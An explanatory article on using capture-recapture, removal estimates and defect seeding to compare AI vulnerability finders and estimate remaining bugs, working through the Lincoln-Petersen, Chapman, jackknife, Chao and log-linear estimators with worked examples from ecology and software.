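# Capture-recapture and defect seeding for comparing AI vulnerability finders and estimating remaining bugs

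## How two overlapping bug lists can estimate a hidden total

Capture-recapture is a group of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count directly. Ecologists developed it for animals. They catch and mark some, release them, then catch a second group and infer the total from how many in that group are marked. In software, the population is the bugs in a piece of code, and each finder corresponds to a day of trapping. A finder is any person, tool or AI system that searches the code and returns a list of bugs. Researchers at Bell Labs applied the method to reviews of software requirements and designs in the early 1990s. Seeding is a related technique that involves planting known bugs in the code and measuring what share of them a finder catches.

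Several AI systems now search the same code for vulnerabilities, the bugs an attacker can exploit, so a maintainer may have two or more bug lists for one program. With two lists, the maintainer may want to know how many bugs both finders missed and which finder is better. In *The Undiscovered*, the security researcher Dan Geer (2015) explained why the number of missed bugs matters for policy. Fixing one vulnerability makes a product noticeably safer if it has six, but makes no measurable difference if it has six thousand, and the effort might then do more good elsewhere.

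### From the overlap to a total

Suppose the first finder returns n1 bugs and the second returns n2, with m bugs on both lists. The second finder has then found m of the n1 bugs on the first list. If the first list is a fair sample of all N bugs in the code, the second finder should have found about the same share of the whole:

n2 / N = m / n1, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m.

Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. In Geer's example, someone catches and bands 41 frogs in a pond, then catches 62 a week later and finds that 6 are banded. The second catch included 6 of the 41 banded frogs, or about 15%, so its 62 frogs should be about 15% of the pond's total. That gives an estimate of 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. If one AI system reports 41 real bugs in a program and another reports 62, with 6 in common, together they have found 97 different bugs. The estimated total is again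 about 424, which leaves about 327 that neither system found.

The formula does not require equally skilled finders. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) derive it from probabilities in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*. If the first finder has probability p1 of finding any particular bug and the second has probability p2, the expected lengths of their lists are N × p1 and N × p2, where N is the total number of bugs. If the finders work independently, the expected overlap is N × p1 × p2. Multiplying the two lengths and dividing by the overlap cancels both probabilities and leaves N.

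It is easy to divide the overlap by the size of the wrong list. *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a tutorial by a Microsoft data scientist, gives an example in which internal engineers find 40 bugs and outside researchers find 20, with 4 in common. The tutorial takes the outsiders' success rate to be 4 out of 20, or 20%, and estimates a total of 100 bugs. But the outsiders found 4 of the 40 bugs the engineers found, a rate of 10%, and the tutorial's own formula gives a total of 200.

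A small overlap also makes the answer jumpy. With 5 shared bugs instead of 6, Geer's figures give 508. With 7 they give 363, and with none the formula divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction for small samples:

N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

Geer recommends this version, which gives an estimate of 377 frogs. It is steadier, though the estimate still falls from 440 to 330 when the overlap rises from 5 to 7. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, also chose Chapman's formula for inspections by two people. The formula gives an estimate even when the lists share nothing (2,645 in this example), but that estimate deserves little trust because no matches support it.

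A comparison of two finders can be sound even if the estimated total is badly wrong. A finder's recall is the share of all the bugs present that it finds. In the example, the estimated recall is 41/424, or about 10%, for the first system and 62/424, or about 15%, for the second. The 424 cancels in the ratio of the two, so the second system's recall is about one and a half times the first's whether the program holds 200 bugs or 20,000. The comparison does require confirmed counts from a frozen snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the code that both finders scan.

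### What has to be true of the code and the finders

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) worked out what each of the ecologists' assumptions would mean for a software inspection. Ecologists need a closed population, with no births, deaths or migration between catches. For code, that means nobody adds or fixes a bug between scans. Briand and colleagues thought inspections met this condition, since every inspector normally reads the same document. A frozen snapshot of the code also meets it. A project violates it by fixing the first finder's bugs before the second finder starts, because the second finder cannot rediscover those bugs and the overlap shrinks for a reason unrelated to how many bugs are left.

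They worried most about the assumption that every bug is equally easy to find. Two finders may differ in skill, but for each finder, every bug must have the same detectability, meaning the probability that the finder detects it in one scan. Real bugs differ a great deal. A missing length check in a short function is easier to find than a fault that appears only when two threads run in a particular order. If both finders find the same easy bugs, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. Statisticians have built models that allow for unequal detectability, with mixed success.

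The finders must also work independently, so that a find by one does not change the other's chance of finding the same bug. In the pond, banding a frog must not make it harder or easier to catch again. With software, the assumption fails if the second finder has read the first one's reports, and it may fail without any contact if two AI systems share an underlying model and so miss the same bugs. Tassi, le Meur and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, reviewed studies that used the same method to count patients. They note that positive dependence, where presence on one list makes presence on the other more likely, produces an underestimate, and negative dependence an overestimate. If one finder took the file parsers and the other the network layer, the negative dependence would be extreme. Their lists would share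 almost no bugs, and the formula would greatly overestimate the total.

Finally, someone has to correctly decide which reports in the two lists describe the same bug. Ecologists can identify a recaptured bird by the number on its leg band, but bug reports have no such number, and two finders may describe the same flaw quite differently.

Two lists are not enough to test these assumptions. They supply three counts (bugs on both lists, on the first only, and on the second only), and the model has three unknowns (N, p1 and p2), so it fits any data perfectly whether or not the assumptions hold. Tassi and colleagues point out that testing for dependence always takes at least one more source than the ones under test, and they repeat the advice to use three or more. For software, Geer similarly suggested commissioning at least three independent penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to expose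 weaknesses) against the same target.

### Capture histories

With more finders, simple totals lose information, so statisticians keep a capture history for each bug, recording which finders found it. Fewster (2015) writes an animal's history as a row of digits, with 1 for each occasion when it was caught and 0 for each when it was not. The table below uses this notation for two finders, with invented bugs and Geer's counts.

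| Example of a bug | Finder A | Finder B | Bugs with this history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow in the image parser | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing permission check on file upload | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Memory used after release in the session cache | 0 | 1 | 56 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

A maintainer wants the number in the bottom row, the bugs that both finders missed, but no data set can contain it. El-Emam and Laitenberger present the two-list estimate as a way to fill it in. Among the bugs that A found, B found 6 and missed 35. If the finders are independent, the ratio of B's hits to misses should be the same among the bugs that A missed. B found 56 of those, so it should have missed 56 × 35 / 6, or about 327. Adding the 97 known bugs gives 424 again.

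Three finders produce seven visible histories, compared with three for two finders, and the extra rows make it possible to test assumptions or fit a richer model. The whole table is therefore worth keeping for anyone running several finders, since it gives each finder's total and can't be reconstructed from those totals.

### Deciding what counts as one bug

The formulas use counts of distinct bugs, but finders return reports, and one report doesn't always correspond to one bug. A faulty function that ten other functions call may produce ten reports with the same root cause. Conversely, Geer warns that what looks like one patch may fix several flaws.

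In recent tests of AI finders, the count depends heavily on what is counted. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests AI agents on vulnerabilities in mobile software, records 77 test configurations in which an agent triggered a vulnerability, but these involved only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven AI models submitted 334 reports. Reviewers rejected 58, set aside 28 as valid duplicates, and counted the other 248 as unique *within the reporting model*, so a bug that two models found counts once for each of them. This is reasonable for ranking the models, but it would ruin an estimate of the total, which depends on recognising shared bugs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) recommends that reports on AI bug-finding give separate figures for raw candidates, deduplicated candidates, submitted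 reports and accepted findings. Without at least the deduplicated and accepted figures, an outsider cannot tell which number to use in the formula.

Confirmation, the step of checking that a reported bug is real, matters because a false alarm on one list looks just like a rare bug that the other finder missed. If the second system's list had included 18 false bugs alongside its 62 real ones, and nobody had removed them, the estimate would have been 41 × 80 / 6, or 547 instead of 424. Tassi and colleagues cite the general rule that if only one of two lists contains false cases, the estimated total is too high by a factor of one divided by that list's precision (the share of its entries that are real). If someone has measured the precision on a sample, multiplying the estimate by it removes the error. The rule does not cover false alarms that both finders raise, which count as matches. Adding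 three of these to Geer's original figures would lower the estimate from 424 to 318.

A matching error distorts the estimate more than a false alarm does. One extra false alarm on the second list adds about 7 to the estimate, while one missed match adds 85 because it lowers the overlap from 6 to 5. Ecologists met this problem when they began to identify animals from genetic samples. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) recounts, laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which raise the count without adding to the overlap. The same thing happens when two finders describe a bug so differently that nobody matches their reports. Mistakenly merging two different bugs, by contrast, lowers the estimate.

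Microsoft's tutorial suggests looking for matches in the code's history as well as in the reports. If an outsider's bug affected version 1.0 but not version 2.0, and a change at that place in the code removed it, the bug counts as shared, even if the change had nothing to do with the outside report. This catches matches that comparing the reports' wording would miss, but it risks crediting the engineers with bugs they removed by accident, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

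### Whether bugs are countable at all

Software tester Michael Bolton rejects such estimates entirely in DevelopSense's *Another Silly Quantitative Model*, a response to a blog post in which John D. Cook presented the two-list formula. "Bugs are relationships, not things in the world," Bolton writes. He describes a bug as a gap between what someone perceives in a product and what that person wants, and a product owner can remove one by declaring that it isn't a bug. He also argues that bugs don't form a single population. Design mistakes, slow responses and misunderstood requirements have so little in common that he compares counting them together to counting every organism in a given place. Finally, he argues that nobody can estimate how many bugs remain because testing can never show that the last one is gone. That conclusion doesn't seem to us to follow, since ecologists can estimate a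 frog population without catching every frog.

Cook replied in the comments that the point about the last bug is logically correct but has limited practical value. Cook also conceded that most software testing is far more complex than proofreading, where the formula might be practical.

The Windows kernel benchmark supports Bolton's complaint that a count treats all bugs as equally important. The DeepSeek model found 19 unique bugs and the Grok model found 25, but the benchmark's estimate of the bounties (rewards for reporting bugs) was $68,000 for DeepSeek's bugs and $57,500 for Grok's. Which model is better depends on whether the buyer cares about the number of bugs or their value.

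Narrowing the count and writing down the rules partly answers the objection that bugs are judgements. Microsoft's tutorial says that nobody can count all unknown bugs, so it limits the estimate to a known class, such as memory corruption. It gives one possible definition of the total as the number of bugs that current methods would find if testing went on forever. If there is also a rule for confirming reports (say, a reviewer must reproduce the crash) and a rule for merging them (two reports are one bug if a single fix cures both), two people working separately should arrive at nearly the same list. Writing the rules still takes the judgement Bolton describes, but others can read and dispute them.

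A different rule for what counts as one bug gives a different total. Suppose the 41 and 62 bugs were distinct crash locations, and merging them by root cause left 30 and 45, with 5 shared. The estimate would drop from 424 to 270 even though the code is the same. Both estimates could be right, because the first counts crash locations and the second counts root causes.

Even with a strict rule, the total may not be finite. *PROBE* (2026), a study of AI coding agents as bug finders, reports that a model with "a stable core of high-probability findings and an infinite pool of rare findings" fits the agents' results well. If that holds generally, a figure like 424 estimates the bugs that the two finders could practically reach, and longer searches would continue to find more.

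## How unequal detectability and shared blind spots distort the estimate

A hypothetical program has 100 bugs, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Two identical finders scan it separately. Each has a 0.8 probability of finding an easy bug and a 0.1 probability of finding a hard one, so on average each finds 40 easy bugs and 5 hard ones, for a total of 45. Both find a given easy bug with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a given hard bug with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so on average they share 32 easy bugs and 0.5 hard ones. The two-list formula then gives an estimate of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62 bugs.

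If the second finder instead has the opposite strengths, with a 0.1 chance of catching each easy bug and a 0.8 chance of catching each hard one, it still finds 45 bugs. But the chance that both finders catch a given bug is now 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for either kind, so they share only 8 bugs, and the formula gives 45 × 45 / 8, or about 253.

| | Same strengths | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs each finder finds | 45 | 45 |
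| Bugs they share | 32.5 | 8 |
| Estimated total (true total 100) | 62 | 253 |
| Estimated bugs that both missed | 5 | 171 |
| Bugs that both really missed | 42.5 | 18 |

Both estimates are wrong because the first list overrepresents easy bugs, which make up 40 of its 45 entries. A second finder with the same strengths rediscovers 72% of that list but finds only 45% of all the bugs, while a finder with the opposite strengths rediscovers only 18% of the list.

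A short formula covers both cases. Write p1 and p2 for the two finders' average detectabilities (0.45 each here) and c for the covariance between them, which is the average over all bugs of the product of the two detectabilities, minus p1 × p2. Then

estimate = N × p1 × p2 / (p1 × p2 + c).

If the same bugs are easy for both finders, c is positive (0.1225 for the identical pair) and the estimate comes out too low. If one finder's easy bugs are the other's hard ones, c is negative (−0.1225 for the opposite pair) and the estimate comes out too high. This is the epidemiologists' rule about positive and negative dependence, but here the dependence comes entirely from some bugs being easier to find than others, not from one finder influencing the other.

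Unequal detectability therefore does not distort the estimate if it affects only one finder. If the second finder had a detectability of 0.45 on every bug, c would be zero, the finders would share 20.25 bugs, and the estimate would be exactly 100. A reviewer who picked 45% of the files at random and found every bug in them would come close to this. The review would be slow, but its list of bugs would improve the estimate more than a list from another finder with the usual strengths.

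The comparison between the finders is still correct in both cases, since each finds 45 bugs. But their true recall is 45%, and the estimate is 72% for the identical pair and 18% for the opposite pair. Equal recall also doesn't make two finders interchangeable. The identical pair finds 57.5 different bugs between them and the opposite pair finds 82, so a maintainer who can afford two finders is better off with the opposite pair, even though its small overlap makes the estimated total alarmingly high.

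### Four models of detectability

Ecologists expect unequal detectability and have a standard set of models for it, with labels that come from *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations* (Otis, Burnham and colleagues, 1978). In these labels, t stands for time, because a cold, wet day may keep animals away from the traps, and h stands for heterogeneity, which means that detectability varies from animal to animal. In software, t covers differences between finders.

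| Model | Bugs | Finders | Usual estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | All equally easy to find | All equally good | Maximum likelihood |
| Mt | All equally easy to find | Differ | Lincoln-Petersen (two lists), maximum likelihood |
| Mh | Differ | All equally good | Jackknife, Chao's lower bound |
| Mth | Differ | Differ | Sample coverage |

Geer's column swaps the definitions of Mh and Mt, describing Mh as the model in which inspectors differ and Mt as the one in which faults differ. Anyone who relies on the column to choose an estimator from the ecological literature will choose the wrong one.

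The two-list formula assumes Mt, so differences in overall skill do not distort its estimate. The identical finders in the example fit Mh. The finders with opposite strengths fit none of the four models. Even Mth does not fit them, because it computes each detectability by multiplying one number for the finder by another for the bug. A finder that is better on one bug must then be better on all of them by the same factor. Briand and colleagues point out that the model therefore leaves out inspectors who look for particular types of defect. It also leaves out AI systems that specialise.

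Otis and colleagues also define a model, Mb, for animals that become more or less likely to enter traps after their first capture. Briand and colleagues did not use it for inspections because its estimators depend on the order of the trapping days, and inspectors reading the same document have no natural order.

Adding finders does not correct the estimate if the model treats all bugs alike. Five finders identical to the first one would together find about 70 of the 100 bugs. They would find most of the easy bugs three, four or five times, and under M0 so many repeats imply that almost no bugs remain. The M0 estimate of the total is about 71, so a maintainer would conclude that one bug remained when there were about 30.

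### Estimators for bugs that differ

Mh is hard to fit because it has a separate unknown detectability for every bug, including the bugs that nobody has found. The usual estimators avoid estimating each one by working from a few counts. Let D be the number of different bugs seen, t the number of scans, f1 the number of bugs found in exactly one scan, and f2 the number found in exactly two. Bugs found once or twice are most like the bugs that are never found, so f1 and f2 provide most of the information about how many bugs were missed.

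*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) divides reports from paid crowd testers into successive batches and treats each batch as a scan. It includes a small table that is convenient for trying out the estimators, in which six batches contain 12 different bugs. Seven bugs appear in only one batch each, two in two batches, two in three, and one in five.

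*Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (Burnham and Overton, 1978) bases its estimator on the jackknife, a general statistical technique for reducing bias. The estimator measures how much the count drops when one scan is left out, and extrapolates from that drop to the total number of bugs.

1. Leave out one scan. The count falls by the number of bugs that only that scan found. Averaged over all t scans, the loss is f1 / t.
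2. Assume that the shortfall (the true total minus the count) shrinks in proportion to 1/t as scans accumulate.
3. Two counts, one from t scans and one from t − 1, are then enough to solve for the total, which is D + f1 × (t − 1) / t.

For the crowdtesting table this gives 12 + 7 × 5/6, or about 18 bugs. The assumption in the second step is approximate, and higher-order versions replace it with longer formulas that also use f2, f3 and so on. The second-order jackknife instead adds f1 × (2t − 3) / t and subtracts f2 × (t − 2)² / (t × (t − 1)), which gives about 21, and the third-order version gives 24. Each order removes more bias but magnifies the noise in the counts. Otis and colleagues choose between them by testing whether the next order changes the estimate by more than chance would explain.

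**Chao's lower bound.** The statistician Anne Chao took a different route in the 1980s and settled for a floor under the total. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, go through the derivation. A bug with detectability p has these chances of turning up never, once or twice in t scans:

- never: (1 − p)^t
- once: t × p × (1 − p)^(t−1)
- twice: t × (t − 1) / 2 × p² × (1 − p)^(t−2)

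If every bug had the same p, the expected number never found would equal (t − 1)/t × f1² / (2 × f2), with f1 and f2 at their expected values. If p varies from bug to bug, a standard result in algebra (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality) guarantees that the number never found is at least that large. The total is therefore at least

D + (t − 1)/t × f1² / (2 × f2).

Many authors drop the factor (t − 1)/t, which is close to 1 when there are many scans, and write the bound as D + f1² / (2 × f2). For the crowdtesting table, the short form gives 12 + 49/4, or about 24, and the full form gives about 22. If no bug turns up exactly twice, Chao and Colwell replace f1² / (2 × f2) with f1 × (f1 − 1) / 2 to avoid dividing by zero.

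The first-order jackknife estimates 18 bugs, which is below Chao's lower bound of 22. The jackknife estimate is therefore probably too low, although with only 12 bugs found, either figure could be off by a good deal.

**Sample coverage.** This estimator is for Mth. Wang and colleagues' table has 22 finds, counting repeats, and 7 of them are of bugs found only once. The other 15 make up 68% of the finds, so the estimated coverage, meaning the share of all detectability that belongs to bugs already seen, is 68%. If all bugs were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be the 12 distinct bugs found divided by 0.68, or 17.6. A second term corrects for differences in detectability and is larger when a few bugs account for many of the repeats. Here, one bug appears in five batches, and the correction adds 6.4, for a total of 24. *A sample coverage approach to multiple-system estimation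 with application to census undercount* (1998) extended the idea to three lists that may depend on each other.

Nobody knows the true total behind the crowdtesting table, but the same arithmetic can be run where the total is known. Otis and colleagues use an experiment in Edinburgh in which an ecologist "captured" taxicabs by noting which ones passed certain points on ten days. The city had 420 cabs, and 283 passed at least once. The last column of the table below gives the average results for the five identical finders.

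| | Crowdtesting example | Edinburgh taxicabs | Five identical finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Different items seen | 12 | 283 | 70.5 |
| Seen once (f1) | 7 | 142 | 16.7 |
| Seen twice (f2) | 2 | 81 | 6.2 |
| First-order jackknife | 18 | 411 | 84 |
| Second-order jackknife | 21 | 467 | 91 |
| Chao's lower bound (full form) | 22 | 395 | 88 |
| True total | Unknown | 420 | 100 |

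For the taxicabs, Otis and colleagues' selection procedure gave a jackknife estimate of 471, which is 12% too high, with a 95% interval from 418 to 524. The simpler first-order jackknife would have been closer. For the five finders, all three estimates are more accurate than M0's 71 but still too low.

The jackknife and sample coverage give point estimates, which can be too low or too high. Otis and colleagues found the jackknife as much as 17% too low and 15% too high in some of their simulated populations. Chao's formula gives a lower bound, and the true total may be far above it. According to *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016), the bound falls severely short when the population is highly varied. For two identical finders, the full formula doesn't improve on the earlier estimate, because 57.5 + 1/2 × 25² / (2 × 32.5) is also about 62.

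Chao's lower bound also assumes that a given bug's chance of being found is the same in every scan, and it can exceed the true number of bugs when that chance varies. For example, if two finders with opposite strengths find 74 bugs once (f1) and 8 bugs twice (f2) in a program with 100 bugs, the "lower bound" is 253. Repeated runs of one AI model with the same settings should meet the condition fairly well, but runs of different models may not.

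### Log-linear models for three or more lists

With at least three lists, analysts can model the dependence between finders directly. They usually use a log-linear model, which *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) describes as the most frequent choice in the social sciences. For three finders, the model writes the logarithm of the expected number of bugs with each capture history as the sum of a constant, a term for each finder (some find more than others), a term for each pair (some pairs agree more than chance would suggest), and a term for all three together.

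The full model has eight terms, but three finders supply only seven visible counts, so statisticians normally set the three-way term to zero. The missing count then follows from the other seven:

missed by all = (found by all three × the three counts for one finder alone) / (the three counts for exactly two finders),

where each group of three counts is multiplied together.

Three finders identical to those in the example would produce these average counts: 25.65 bugs found by all three, 6.85 found by each pair but not the third, and 5.65 found by each finder alone. A model with no pair terms, which assumes the finders are independent, estimates a total of about 65 bugs. Adding the pair terms raises the estimate to 78, which is closer but still 22 bugs too low.

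Setting the three-way term to zero assumes that the odds ratio for finders A and B is the same among the bugs that C found as among the bugs that C missed. This ratio is the odds that B finds a bug that A found, divided by the odds that B finds a bug that A missed. It is 1 if A and B are independent and above 1 if they tend to find the same bugs. In this example it is 3.1 among the bugs that C found and 7.9 among those it missed, so the assumption is false. Nobody could tell from the three lists alone, because calculating the 7.9 requires the number of bugs that all three finders missed.

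### The assumption that no data can test

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that every method of this kind relies on an assumption that the lists cannot test. The lists show how the observed bugs are distributed over the visible histories, but a model needs an assumption to connect that distribution to the unseen bugs. Two models can fit the observed data equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. Stephen Fienberg, who developed log-linear models for this purpose, had already conceded in 1972 that "We have no way of checking this assumption."

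If the 50 hard bugs in the example are replaced with 5,000 very hard ones, each with a detectability of 0.001, the program has 5,050 bugs instead of 100. Each of two identical finders still finds 45 bugs on average. They now share an average of 32.0 instead of 32.5, so the formula estimates a total of 63 bugs instead of 62. A maintainer could not tell the two programs apart from a pair of lists.

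Some assumptions in a log-linear model are testable. Leaving out the pair terms, for example, restricts the pattern of visible counts. For the three identical finders, the independence model predicts that all three will find about 21.5 of the same bugs, but the actual average is 25.65. This mismatch would be plain with thousands of bugs, but with 63 it would often look like chance. Fienberg advised using as few terms as the data allow, because each extra term makes the estimate less stable. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to keep every term except the highest, because wrongly omitting a term can bias the total without limit. The choice is hard with a short bug list, and neither option removes the untestable assumption.

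Adding more lists does not remove this problem either. With four lists, the standard assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues doubt that anyone can judge whether it is plausible. In their main example, they estimate civilian deaths in the Kosovo war from four lists that together named 4,400 people. The standard assumption, which sets the four-way term to zero, gives 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming instead that two of the lists, both compiled from interviews with refugees, were independent gives 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. They prefer the second figure because they can argue for its assumption from how the two organisations worked. Neither organisation tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses, and they interviewed in similar places.

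Some models divide the population into a fixed number of hidden classes and treat the finders' lists as independent within each class. The example program, with its easy and hard bugs, has two such classes. The data can determine the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes, so two classes require at least four finders, each producing one list. Even then, the analyst has to assume that there are two classes rather than three.

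Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate if no assumption is defensible for the data set. That seems the right default for two bug lists when we know nothing about how the finders work.

### What a maintainer can still say

In *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) accept that the full total may be impossible to estimate when detectability varies, so they estimate only the part of the population whose detectability exceeds some threshold. For software, this would leave out the 5,000 very hard bugs, which is honest as long as the threshold is published with the estimate. This approach also suits a maintainer who only wants to know whether another scan of the same kind is worth paying for.

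Another is to give a range. For two lists, Sun and colleagues' approach comes down to

total = bugs seen + R × (found by A only × found by B only) / found by both,

where R is the odds ratio between the finders. Setting R to 1 gives the ordinary two-list estimate. A maintainer who doesn't know R may still be willing to limit it. For the identical finders, a range from 1 to 3 gives between 62 and 72 bugs, which misses the truth, and a range from 1 to 10 gives between 62 and 106. The true value of R in that example is 8.8, which is probably higher than most people would have guessed. For Geer's counts of 41 and 62 with 6 shared, letting R go up to 3 turns the single figure of 424 into a range from 424 to 1,077.

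The direction of the dependence is enough to show whether the ordinary estimate is a lower or upper bound, apart from sampling error. It is a lower bound if R is at least 1 and an upper bound if R is at most 1. Sun and colleagues give examples of both kinds of dependence. Death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases of a disease, so the same patients tend to appear in both. Clinics that serve separate districts have few patients in common. Two finders that both detect conspicuous crashes would overlap in the same way as the death certificates and hospital records.

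The third remedy is to sort the bugs into groups that are about equally hard to find, estimate each group separately and add the results. In the example, this gives the correct total of 100 on average for both pairs of finders. With the identical pair, the easy bugs give 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and the hard ones give 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50. With the opposite pair, each group gives 40 × 5 / 4 = 50.

Two identical finders share no hard bugs about 60% of the time, and the formula then divides by zero. Chapman's small-sample correction gives 35 hard bugs if they share none and 17 if they share one, both well below the true 50. Geer describes 1993 simulations by Vander Wiel and Votta, who recommended grouping faults only if each group is large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of the same faults. Otis and colleagues left grouping out of their monograph because ecologists rarely have enough data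 for it.

Bugs also don't come labeled by how hard they are to find. Some software researchers have tried grouping them by the number of finders that caught them, but this is circular because the groups used to interpret the finders' lists come from those same lists. Grouping by type of bug is safer, since a reviewer can record whether a bug is a memory error or a missing permission check without knowing who found it. If type predicts difficulty only loosely, some dependence between finders will remain within each group.

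Statisticians have also built such recorded characteristics into the other estimators. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) describes a version of Chao's bound that uses regression on these characteristics instead of separate groups. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) similarly includes them in log-linear models, which it combines with bounds. When this method was applied to deaths in Peru's internal conflict, the estimated range widened as the permitted dependence grew.

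### Whether AI finders share blind spots

AI finders may be positively dependent because developers train many of them on much the same public code and published vulnerability reports. Those sources contain many examples of some mistakes, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and few of others, such as a flaw in one company's rules about who may approve a payment. Two systems trained on them could both be good at finding the first kind and poor at finding the second, even if they never exchanged reports. As with the identical finders in the example, their large overlap would wrongly suggest that little was left to find.

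This is a hypothesis, and the opposite is possible, because different instructions, tools or search strategies could push two systems towards different parts of the code. Briand and colleagues likewise note that human inspectors find more defects in common when they collaborate and fewer when they specialise.

Testing whether two systems miss bugs independently requires bugs that somebody found or planted without using either system. Suppose a frozen snapshot contains 100 such bugs and each system misses 55. If their misses are unrelated, both should miss about 30 of the same bugs. The identical finders would both miss about 42, and the finders with opposite strengths would both miss 18.

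Some bugs are hard for every finder, so a high count of bugs missed by two AI systems would not be enough to show that shared training data is the cause. A fairer test would compare pairs of finders with similar recall. Shared training becomes a more likely explanation if two AI systems miss more of the same bugs than an AI system and a human reviewer do, and if the gap persists within each type of bug. A shared underlying model or similar instructions could still produce the same pattern, so the test would need to vary those separately.

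Repeated runs of a single model are the extreme case of shared blind spots. Each bug has about the same detectability in every run, which suits the jackknife and Chao's bound. But a bug that the model cannot recognise has zero detectability in every run. It would not be counted in f1 or f2 even after a hundred runs, so any estimate from those runs covers only the bugs the model can find.

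## What scan order does when bugs are fixed between scans

A maintainer who receives a list of vulnerabilities usually wants to fix them before an attacker finds them. If a second finder then scans the repaired code, the two lists have no bugs in common and the two-list estimate is useless. For lists of 41 and 62 bugs, even Chapman's correction would give the same figure whether the code had started with 110 bugs or 10,000.

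AI systems have scanned curl and Firefox one after another, with bugs fixed between scans. The bug-bounty company HackerOne has used the only clue such scans leave, which is the drop in the number of bugs found from one scan to the next.

### Estimating the total from a falling catch

Ecologists call this a removal estimate, because they take the animals they catch out of the population. Suppose the code has N bugs and each scan finds the same share p of the bugs still present. The first scan finds n1 = N × p bugs and leaves N × (1 − p). The second finds n2 = N × (1 − p) × p. Dividing the second catch by the first gives n2 / n1 = 1 − p, so p = (n1 − n2) / n1, and therefore

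N = n1 / p = n1² / (n1 − n2).

In Geer's example, a first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond, and a second hunt of the same length removes 57. The catch falls by 21 out of 78, so each hunt catches about 27% of the frogs present, and the pond originally held 78² / 21, or about 290. The two hunts remove 135, which leaves about 155.

This is the two-list formula, with the second list and the overlap inferred from the assumption that the two hunts were equally good rather than measured. Under that assumption, the second hunt would have caught about 78 frogs in an untouched pond. It caught 57, so the other 21 must be frogs that the first hunt had already taken. Two lists of 78 with an overlap of 21 give 78 × 78 / 21, which is again 290.

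Lockwood and Schneider (2000), in *Stream Fish Population Estimates by Mark-and-Recapture and Depletion Methods*, say that depletion estimates require that few fish enter or leave the stretch of stream, that all fish are equally easy to catch, and that effort and ease of catching stay the same between passes. For software, the finders must have equal recall, every bug must be equally detectable, and the repairs must not introduce new bugs.

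*Accuracy of Removal Electrofishing Estimates of Trout Abundance in Rocky Mountain Streams* (Meyer and High, 2011) argues that equal effort means covering the whole habitat thoroughly on every pass, which equal time does not achieve because the first pass has more fish to handle. Giving two AI systems the same computing budget has the same weakness. A system that spends most of its budget confirming the first ten bugs it meets will get further into the code if someone has already fixed them.

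Even if all the conditions hold, chance can move the estimate a long way, because the formula divides by the difference between two noisy counts. Lockwood and Schneider's standard error is n1 × n2 × √(n1 + n2) / (n1 − n2)², or about 117 for Geer's frogs. The rough 95% interval runs from 55 to 524, so its lower end is below the 135 frogs already in the bucket. Lockwood and Schneider consider two-pass estimates quite unreliable if each pass catches 20% or less of the population.

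### Evidence from fish populations of known size

Fisheries biologists have tested the removal estimate by stocking or marking a known number of fish, then stunning them with an electric current and netting them in repeated passes. Mäntyniemi, Romakkaniemi and Arjas, in *Bayesian removal estimation of a population size under unequal catchability*, reanalysed a 1970s experiment in which researchers put 150 young brown trout into each of three closed stretches of stream. The first two catches were 62 and 26 in one stretch, 57 and 28 in another, and 66 and 25 in the last. For these catches, the formula gives totals of 107, 112 and 106. Those totals would leave between 15 and 27 trout in each stretch after two passes, but between 59 and 65 actually remained.

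The researchers continued for 20 passes and caught 141, 144 and 146 of the trout. A model that treated all the trout as equally catchable gave totals that were too low, even with all 20 catches. A model that let catchability vary from fish to fish did better, but its totals were too low after four passes and stabilized only after about twelve, and few software projects will pay for that many scans.

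Meyer and High ran a larger test at 23 sites in Idaho. They marked and released trout between nets, then fished each site four times the next day. For trout of at least 10 cm, the two-pass estimate was 25% too low on average, and using all four passes reduced the error only to 17%. For smaller trout, the errors were 37% and 27%. Crews caught 58% of the larger trout on the first pass but only 18% of those still there on the fourth. Errors in the earlier studies they cite ranged from 12% to 88%.

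Catches can fall too fast for two reasons. The easy fish are caught first, leaving fish that are harder to catch, or the survivors become warier after the first shock. Only the first reason applies to bugs, since they do not become wary. If the earlier pair of identical finders work in sequence with fixes in between, the first finds 45 bugs and the second finds 12.5. The removal estimate is then 45² / (45 − 12.5), or 62, the same figure that the two-list formula gave for this pair.

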